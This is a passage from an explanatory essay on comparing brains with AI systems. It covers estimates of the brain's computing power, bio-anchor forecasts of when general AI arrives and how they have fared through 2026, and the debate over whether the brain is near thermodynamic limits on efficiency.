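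Mapping a whole human brain in the same way would produce nearly 2 billion terabytes of data. The cubic millimetre produced 1,600 terabytes, and a human brain is about 1.2 million times as large.

Even a complete wiring map may not be enough to predict what a brain does. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm with only 302 neurons in 1986, and they still cannot predict most of its behaviour from it. The map doesn't record how strong each synapse is, or what the chemicals that drift between unconnected cells do. Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly, whose brain has nearly 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used its wiring map to build a model with very simple neurons, and correctly predicted many of the cells that respond when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed. Nobody could simulate this reaction in 2009. The result also shows that a model with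 simple neurons can make many correct predictions when its wiring is accurate.

Neuroscientists know a good deal about the brain's parts, including how a spike travels, where much of the energy goes and several of the rules by which synapses change. For small brains, they also know a good deal about how the parts connect. But they don't know how changes at individual synapses add up to a new skill, or which of the brain's many processes matter for intelligence. Chiel and colleagues list several processes that AI leaves out, including the regulation of a neuron's energy supply by support cells and the brain's constant background activity. Any of these could be essential to thinking, or could just help keep cells alive.

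### What engineers took from birds

People built flying machines before they fully understood how birds fly. According to the forum post *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, the Wright brothers spent a lot of time watching birds, used simple models of lift and tested wings in a wind tunnel. They kept the bird's wing in their aircraft but left out the feathers and the flapping.

The Wright Flyer also used far more energy than a bird. AI Impacts (2020), a research group, compared how far animals and aircraft could carry a kilogram on one joule. The Wright Flyer of 1903 managed about 4 centimetres, while a wandering albatross managed about 2.2 metres, some 50 times as far. A Boeing 747 manages about 60 centimetres, so the albatross was still two to eight times as efficient after most of a century of engineering. The Boeing carries a kilogram about three times as far as a monarch butterfly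 does on the same energy.

Part of the albatross's lead comes from the wind, which the comparison doesn't count as energy used. A solar-powered drone, the Airbus Zephyr S, scores about 50 times better than the albatross, but that figure leaves out the sunlight. Harvey and Inman (2021), in *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs*, avoided this problem by comparing only steady gliding, in which neither gains energy from the air. They measured how far each glides for the height it loses, and found no definitive evidence that birds are more or less efficient than drones of similar size. Engineers may therefore have matched the efficiency of the bird's wing, but early aircraft flew without matching the bird's overall energy efficiency.

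In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses this history to answer people who think the brain's complexity and efficiency mean advanced AI is far off. He argues that evolution would have favoured an efficient brain even if a simple network ten times as large could think just as well. An animal with the larger brain would need ten times the energy to run it and would have trouble being born. The brain would look complex and efficient whether or not intelligence required those qualities, so they are almost no evidence of how hard general AI is to build. To make a sound objection, a critic has to show that some feature of the brain is probably necessary and that engineers won't find it soon.

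This seems right about energy. A machine can use thousands of times as much power as a brain and still be worth running, so it does not need the brain's energy efficiency. Kokotajlo thinks there is a better case that AI needs the brain's ability to learn from little data. Running a company or leading an army offers few chances to practise, and a system that had to make millions of mistakes to learn would be useless at either. He raises this objection but does not accept it, because he suspects that somebody in 1895 could have made an equally plausible one about controlling an aircraft in flight.

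He also collected figures on early engines and found that people first flew at about the time when engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. He infers that engine progress determined the decade in which people first flew, while insight determined who flew first. The events of 1903 support both claims. Samuel Langley's aircraft had an engine more than four times as powerful as the Wrights' at a similar weight, but it crashed into the Potomac twice. The Wrights flew nine days after the second crash. A strong engine did not make up for a poor design, but once engines were good enough, somebody soon found a better design.

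Kokotajlo calls flight only weak evidence about AI. One important difference is that engineers had known what a wing was for since about 1800, when George Cayley separated the force that holds an aircraft up from the force that pushes it forward. The Wrights could put a small wing in a wind tunnel and measure its lift. Nobody has a similar account of intelligence, so nobody can say with confidence which parts of the brain intelligence requires and which it could do without.

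### What AI's own results add

AI developers have made progress without settling that question. By 2026 language models could solve most problems in a hard school mathematics competition, agents could fix bugs in real software, and an AI system had run the research behind a leading BabyLM entry. These systems don't send spikes between their units, and they are trained with a method that the brain probably doesn't use. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all."

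These results are direct evidence that much intellectual work can run on silicon at a price people will pay. They also weaken the claim that such work takes as much computation as a detailed brain simulation. Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this argument in 2023 by refusing to count success in limited domains, such as producing text, as a sign of human-level intelligence. Their refusal was reasonable when the examples were few and narrow, but it becomes less so with each new kind of work machines can do, unless Stiefel and Coggan specify a task that would change their minds.

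The results are not fully independent of the brain, however. Artificial networks began as simplified models of neurons, and language models learn from text that human brains produced. The success of language models shows that a machine can pick up many human abilities from a record of people using them, but not whether a machine could have developed those abilities from its own experience, as people did.

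Another dispute is over how well machines can handle the physical world. Chiel and colleagues maintain that the largest supercomputers do not yet approximate human intelligence, and cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that much of what people find easy is hard for machines. Their example is driving to work. Enthusiasts for self-driving cars did promise too much too soon, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so the example is weaker than it used to be.

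Olin-Ammentorp notes that no bird can carry hundreds of people across the Pacific, as an airliner can, but he thinks people can still do every task that AI can, only more slowly and with less information. That is doubtful, since programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequence far better than any person could by thinking. Machines may come to do many things that people can't while still lacking some abilities that every child has.

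The brain matters as proof of what is possible only for abilities that machines don't yet have, such as learning a trade from a few months' experience and keeping the skill for life. The brain does this with 20 watts of living tissue, so no law of physics forbids it. But neuroscientists understand these abilities least, which leaves engineers who want to copy them with little guidance.

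## Dating general AI from the brain's computing power

Some forecasters have tried to use the brain's computing power to predict when general AI will arrive, without first learning how the brain works. They estimate how much computing the brain does and when computers will do as much at a price somebody will pay. To do this, they need a figure for brain-equivalent compute, the number of FLOP/s at which a computer could match what the brain does.

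### Scaling up from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did similar work.

- The retina has about a million output fibres. Each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second.
- A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second.
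- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

In an earlier version, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons rather than by size and got 10¹³. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

One of these is what the retina does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed such estimates for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He notes that the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output would need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But nobody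 has shown that doing what the retina does requires networks that large.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is between 1,000 and 1 million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second for the whole brain, while scaling up the estimate based on artificial networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

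### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith considered four methods, one of which was to scale up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate. He also applied this method to the visual cortex. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, he assumed that 1% of the visual cortex's capacity does comparable work and that the network would need 100 times the computing to do it as well as people. These inputs, which he calls "very made-up", give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

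He gives most weight to an estimate based on what the brain's synapses and neurons do. He estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike at a synapse, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1 million FLOP/s for computing whether each of 10¹¹ neurons fires, which gives the same range.

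That range also has to cover learning. Carlsmith thinks it plausibly does, partly because many of the processes involved in learning are slow. He also assumes that other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that drift between cells, add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. Either assumption could be wrong. One research group trained a deep network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and a brain made of such networks might need 10²¹ FLOP/s.

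The third method estimates an upper limit. Erasing a bit uses at least the energy set by the Landauer limit, so a perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP erased only one bit, that would also be the computer's maximum FLOP/s. Erasing eight bits per FLOP lowers the maximum to about 10²¹, and multiplying the way today's chips do lowers it to about 10¹⁹. These figures aren't strict limits on what it takes to match the brain, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOPs and, in theory, a machine can do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Still, several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that matching the brain takes far less computing power.

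The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. One estimate puts the brain level with or below an Nvidia V100, a processor that does up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts instead compared the brain with supercomputers on a test of how fast they follow links through a random network, and estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
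|---|---|
| Retina, detecting edges and movement | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, recognising pictures | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Counting spikes and neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Moving information, compared with a V100 | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Moving information, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ceiling from the Landauer limit | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |

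Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. He compares the problem to studying an old bridge, which may show you that 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, but not whether a better design would need only half as many.

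### Why the answers differ so much

The estimates multiply several uncertain numbers, so their errors multiply too. In the estimate based on counting spikes, the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of 10, the firing rate by a factor of 10 and the FLOP per spike by a factor of 100. Together these account for the whole 10,000-fold range. Better measurements could narrow the ranges for the synapse count and the firing rate, but the FLOP per spike depends on which details of a neuron matter for thinking. Researchers can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a normally behaving animal.

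The answer also depends on whether the computer must do the brain's work or reproduce its parts. IBM's forecast of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s was for simulating a simplified version of every neuron in the cortex. The Blue Brain simulation used about 4 trillion operations per neuron per second, and at that rate a whole brain would take around 3 × 10²³ operations per second. Neither figure measures how much computing a machine needs to do a person's job.

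Each tenfold increase in the estimated computing power needed for general AI pushes back its forecast date. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a requirement 10,000 times higher delays the date by 33 years.

### From running a brain to training one

By Carlsmith's best guess, hardware with enough computing power to match the brain already exists. A single H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In 2020, a V100 cost about $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost around $1 billion, did 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith warned that such hardware would not produce general AI by itself, because someone must still create the software. AI developers do that by training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system.

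His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system, and when a developer could afford it. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), concerns transformative AI, which she defines as a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. A system that could do nearly all intellectual work would presumably qualify, but a less general one might too.

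Cotra used the brain to set six possible training requirements, or anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The table is based on a summary by the research group Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Takes about the computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | Feedback takes 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
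| Genome | The model has as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, medium horizon | Feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | Feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Takes all the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

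The three network anchors, which together have most of the weight, assume a model that does about as much computing as a brain for the same amount of incoming data. Cotra estimated how many parameters such a model would have and how much training data it would need. The data requirement depends on the effective horizon, her term for how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A change to a model that predicts the next word can be judged almost at once, whereas a change to one that learns to run a company might take years to judge. Cotra considered the horizon her largest uncertainty. Going from a short horizon to a medium one, or from medium to long, multiplies the training requirement by about 300.

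She then projected what developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. From all this, she estimated a 10% chance that training a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and about a 78% chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

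By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, as Scott Alexander recounts in his 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* She had come to think that AI might transform the world once it could do most AI research, because it would then speed up its own development. That is a lower bar than automating science in general.

### A lifetime of computing

The lifetime anchor can be checked with simple arithmetic. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI gives Cotra's starting figure as about 10²⁷, which in effect assumes that a machine learns a thousand times less efficiently than a child. Her final median is ten times higher than her starting figure. One reason to think low figures are implausible is that human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Another is that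 low figures implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, had used enough computing to be transformative.

Language models passed the simple figure of 10²⁴ FLOP several years ago. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of that figure, and Epoch AI estimates that Google's 2022 model PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, or about 20 lifetimes. Published estimates for xAI's Grok 4 are around 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 lifetimes. Neither GPT-4 nor Grok 4 could do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

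So a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough to produce general AI with the training methods of those years, but it might be enough with a method that learned as efficiently as a child does. These models are also too small to test Cotra's own version of the anchor, since training Grok 4 took only a twentieth of the 10²⁸ operations in her estimate.

Whether AI models had passed the anchor, the amount of computation a brain performs in thirty years, depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain performs 10²² FLOP in that time, which GPT-3's training had already exceeded. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it performs 10²⁶ FLOP, five times as much as GPT-4's training used.

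### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, rejects this whole way of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay consists mostly of invented conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, so the opposing arguments are his own versions of their views.

His main example is the brain's 20 watts. Nobody would conclude that general AI must run on 20 watts, or that it would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much power, because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also compute in completely different ways, so a brain's FLOP/s should be no better than its watts for predicting when general AI will arrive. The FLOP/s only seem more informative because we know less about how a brain computes than about how it uses energy.

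In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing general AI would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but they have no good way to plot the second and know almost nothing about the third. The computing requirement falls as knowledge grows, and general AI becomes possible when the rising supply meets it. The brain provides a single data point for that requirement, and it comes from evolution, which worked nothing like engineering.

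Yudkowsky is confident that a well-designed mind could use less computing than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so anything a person does at a glance must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. A brain has to make up for its slow neurons by using huge numbers of them in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence every second, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one far more easily than the reverse. Von Neumann also contrasted slow natural parts with fast artificial ones. The argument seems right, but it doesn't show how large the saving would be or how soon anyone would achieve it.

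Epoch AI reasonably suggests that Cotra's result could serve as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives. Her calculation assumes that developers use brute force, training one enormous model with gradually improved 2020 methods, but they will use a method that needs less computing power if they find one. Yudkowsky agrees that such estimates tend to be too high, and for that reason objects to using 2050 as a median. Even as an upper bound, the date holds only if the anchors aren't too low, which nobody can prove.

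The comparison with watts is also a weaker objection than it looks, because computing has a known connection with ability that power lacks. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old before researchers had enough computing to make them work well, and larger training runs have since improved models fairly predictably. Giving a computer more electricity without more operations has no such effect. But the evidence for this connection comes from experiments on artificial networks. It justifies forecasting from trends in computing, but it doesn't show that anything special happens when a machine reaches the brain's level, so Yudkowsky's objection still holds on that narrower point.

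### How the forecasts have done

Moravec was much better at forecasting hardware than AI. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec expected in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them. The supercomputer IBM used for its cat-scale simulation in 2009 was 50 times faster, but no such AI appeared. Moravec's 1998 forecast that cheap machines would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 2020s was sound, if a $10,000 processor counts as cheap. By then he no longer expected AI to arrive with the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines of that speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

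The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023. That was too optimistic, as an H100 does a twentieth of that and costs far more than $1,000. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) nevertheless credits brain-based forecasting with a "surprisingly good track record". It cites Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who both said around 2000 that general AI would arrive in the late 2020s. The praise is premature, because it depends on general AI arriving at about that time.

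Astral Codex Ten examined Cotra's forecast using a report card by John Crox. He compared her assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson, who later updated her model, with data from 2020 to 2025. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computing but far off on algorithms. They expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the measured figure was about 3 times.

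Forecasters multiply the growth in computing by the growth in efficiency to get the growth in "effective compute". Effective compute rose 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold assumed in the models. Over five years, the higher rate gives a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one.

Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress largely because she relied on a single study of image-recognition programs. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, halved every 16 months. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks, where there was more left to improve. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She had also assumed a slower rate than the study found, because she thought progress on such a narrow test might overstate progress towards transformative AI.

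With the measured growth rates, Davidson's model gives about 2030 for general AI instead of 2043. Alexander says that the choice of anchor matters little, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified a more serious weakness. The model used fixed values for the rates of progress in algorithms and prices, so it gave too narrow a range of dates.

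Alexander thinks this history mostly favours Cotra, because progress has stayed measurable in effective compute and the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. That is fair, but Cotra's largest error was about algorithms, and Yudkowsky had said that nobody knew how to plot the growth of knowledge about them. He was also right that 2050 was probably too late. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because none of these forecasts can be confirmed until general AI arrives.

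### How forecasters reason in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, no longer uses the brain to set the computing requirement and considers AI test results better evidence. Its model starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and rates each software task by how long a human expert would take. The forecasters extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. They then guess how long those tasks must be before a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone they call the automated coder. Finally, they adjust for a possible slowdown in the supply of computing and for AI speeding up its own development.

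The guess about task length is as much a matter of judgement as Cotra's horizon was. Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait for feedback during training, while METR measures what the trained model can do, though Alexander treats the two as the same quantity. A model could learn from quick feedback and still manage long tasks, so METR's results don't directly test Cotra's anchors.

Another trend is the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this trend some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. Its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), uses revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers,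 alongside task length.

Surveys of experts give later dates, but the answers depend heavily on how the question defines general AI. In a 2023 survey, the median answer from AI academics was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. In late 2025, the combined estimate from several forecasting sites was a 50% chance of general AI by 2030, while the most optimistic people at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke of 2027 or 2028.

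Individual forecasters are very uncertain too. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. An automated coder need not be general AI, but he thought it 60% likely that AI far better than the best people at nearly everything would follow within three years. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In the August update, they moved their dates slightly earlier again.

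Cotra, who now works at METR, also forecasts from what AI systems can do. In January 2026 she gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts across the board by the end of the year, and a 10% chance that it would do nearly all AI research. Within about two months, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering seemed much too conservative. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* likewise lists revenue, METR's graph and AI's role in building AI among the reasons for expecting general AI sooner. It also notes that AI still struggles to run a business, and gives four reasons why general AI could still be a long way off.

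Some models still use the brain as a measure of computing. Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE, which gives a median of 2034, estimate their training requirement with Cotra's method. The AI Futures Project has dropped this measure, but its members still discuss abilities that people have and AI mostly lacks. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims that current methods will hit a limit, but he finds it plausible that AI can't keep learning as it works and that it needs too much data. Both limits concern how the brain learns, which an estimate of its FLOP/s doesn't cover.

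## How far hardware could pass the brain, and what that means for the speed of progress

How fast general AI would improve after it arrives is a separate question from when it will arrive. If physics allows computers a million times more energy-efficient than a brain, machines that had just reached the human level could still gain a great deal from better chips. If the brain is already close to the physical limit, they would have to improve in some other way.

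### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must produce heat. Suppose a computer stores one bit as a particle in either the left or the right half of a box. To erase the bit, the computer puts the particle in the left half, wherever it was before, so two possible positions become one. Entropy measures how many arrangements a system could be in, and halving that number lowers the entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

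Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At the temperature of the human body, about 310 kelvin, the limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A synaptic operation takes 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules, or 10 million to 100 million times as much.

This overstates the gap, because a synaptic operation does more than erase one bit. If that operation is equivalent to an eight-bit multiplication, a digital circuit that discards both inputs erases 16 bits, and the gap shrinks to a factor of between 600,000 and 6 million. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the brain was about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, according to a passage quoted in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a forum post by DaemonicSigil.

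### Cannell's case that the brain is near a practical limit

The quoted passage comes from Jacob Cannell, who thinks Yudkowsky is badly wrong. In *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, he claims the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best its size permits. He thinks the Landauer limit is far too low a target for any computer that has to give right answers.

An energy barrier between a bit's two states keeps it from switching, but heat occasionally pushes it over the barrier. With a barrier near the Landauer limit, the bit is wrong almost half the time, which makes it useless. At 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules), about five times the limit, it is wrong about 1% of the time. Digital chips need errors to be extremely rare, which takes around one electronvolt, or some 50 times the limit.

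The minimum energy also depends on precision. A synapse works with currents of individual ions, and random variation in the number of ions makes its output less precise. Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many ions, so eight bits, or 256 levels, take about 256², or 65,000 ions. At 0.1 electronvolts each, that is roughly 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. Cannell estimates a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

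He deals with wiring last, treating a wire as a chain of pieces about a nanometre long. Each piece has to copy the bit from the one before, which uses the energy of a bit. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules to send a bit one millimetre, about what engineers measure on real chips. At 10 bits a second, the brain's wiring then needs another 0.1 to 1 watt.

The two minimums add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, so by his own figures it uses 5 to 50 times the minimum. At the usual estimate of 20 watts, it uses 10 to 100 times the minimum.

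The calculation depends heavily on those eight bits, but Cannell cites measurements of around five, close to Olin-Ammentorp's 4.7. By the same rule, 4.7 bits need about 700 ions instead of 65,000, which lowers the minimum energy for arithmetic almost a hundredfold. Cannell defends the higher figure by arguing that synapses vary a lot and the most precise ones account for most of the energy.

Cannell also thinks the brain is slow because power use rises in proportion to speed. A brain-like machine that draws 10 watts at 1,000 steps a second would need about 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. People recognise what they see within a dozen to a hundred steps, and Cannell infers that the brain uses nearly the fewest steps possible, and therefore that no machine could think much faster on the same hardware. Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the brain's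 small number of steps. He argued that a program with thousands of steps in sequence might need far fewer operations in total, and that evolution could never have tried such a program because neurons are too slow.

### What the prize contest turned up

A LessWrong reader was impressed by Cannell's post but felt unable to judge it, so they offered money to anyone who would check it (*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*). More than a hundred technical comments followed. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners, who got $150 each, partly funded by Cannell. The organiser, a self-described layman in the subject, chose them for adding new technical arguments, so the prizes don't show that the winners were right.

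DaemonicSigil, one of the four, accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but argues that the computer need not turn all that energy into heat. In principle, it can recover most of the energy when it erases the bit and must lose only kT ln 2. Physics also doesn't require a machine to multiply with noisy currents. The minimum energy for a digital eight-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue one. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

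The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, another winner, disputed the model of wires. A signal crosses a wire a tenth of a millimetre long so fast that the voltage rises along the whole length almost at once. The pieces of the wire never hold different values, so none has to overwrite an old bit with its neighbour's new one, and the Landauer limit doesn't apply to each piece separately.

A third winner, who goes by spxtr, searched a catalogue of cables and found a counterexample to Cannell's lower bound of 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. A one-watt signal sent through 100 metres of a certain rigid coaxial cable loses 0.906 watts as heat. The cable could in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second, so each bit loses about 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre. Nobody could fit such a cable on a chip, and spxtr agrees that wires on real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules, but attributes this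 to engineering constraints.

The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, is now much more sceptical of it and thinks the model of wires is probably invalid. Cannell replied to DaemonicSigil that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, such as brains and today's chips, which lose the energy of a bit when they erase it. Reversible computers, which would recover the energy, may never be practical at room temperature, and he says hardly anyone is working on them. He conceded that he should state the restriction more carefully.

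The critics seem right that the brain is nowhere near a thermodynamic limit. Cannell's remaining claim, about what engineers can build, can't be settled by the laws of nature.

### How much room ordinary chips have left

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated this for CMOS, the technology used in nearly all digital chips. They assumed irreversible circuits and four-bit numbers, and calculated the least energy an arithmetic operation could use, including the energy for switching transistors, the energy used in the wires between them and the energy lost to leakage current.

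They estimated the transistors' energy use by multiplying two uncertain numbers, the energy per switch and the number of switches per operation. Switching a transistor reliably takes at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. A four-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time, but a real chip also needs control circuits, so they allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. Together, the ranges span a factor of more than 3,000. With wires and leakage included, their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023.

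At that limit, a multiplication and the addition after it would take about 0.0004 picojoules, which is 1/70 to 1/700 of the energy of a synaptic operation. If a four-bit multiplication is equivalent to a synaptic operation, Cannell's restricted claim looks too strong even without reversible computing.

Besides doing arithmetic, a chip has to fetch data from memory. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules as the present energy for reading one bit from separate memory, so fetching a four-bit weight takes about 20 picojoules, almost 50,000 times their minimum for using it. For a whole brain's worth of weights, Cannell estimates that reading 10¹⁵ bits from a GPU's memory takes 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. A brain keeps its weights in place and moves about 10,000 times less data over such distances. To be more efficient than the brain overall, a chip will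 need nearby memory or batching.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100's best efficiency as 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits, or 1.4 picojoules for a multiplication and an addition. That is 5 to 50 times the energy of a synaptic operation. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, chips would match the energy efficiency of a synaptic operation 5 to 12 years after the H100's release in 2022, and would reach the full 200-fold improvement after about 16 years, around 2039.

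### Why a brain near the limit would mean slow progress

Cannell's interest in the brain's efficiency comes from a worry about sudden leaps in AI. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the best possible hardware, machines could reach the human level and still have about two decades of chip improvements ahead of them. AI that designed its own hardware might make those improvements in much less time. But if the brain is near the limit, reaching its level uses up most of the possible improvement, and such a leap can't happen.

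The argument assumes that general AI needs about as many operations as a brain, that those operations can't take much less energy than they do in a brain, and that further progress would have to come mainly from saving energy. Ho and colleagues' estimate casts doubt on the second assumption. The third is weaker still, because a machine can use more power than a brain. In the comments under DaemonicSigil's post, one critic pointed out that an AI could run on more GPUs. Cannell replied that Nvidia didn't yet make a million top-end ones a year and couldn't quickly make many times more. That was a fair point at the time, but a single site in Memphis now has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

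Software is also improving, and faster than chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post by Byrnes, collects three estimates that the computing needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. A threefold gain each year would compound to about 240-fold in five years, more than the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues think remains in chips. Cannell expects little further improvement in software because he thinks modern AI has already copied the brain's basic method, though he admits that this part of his case is "softer and less quantitative".

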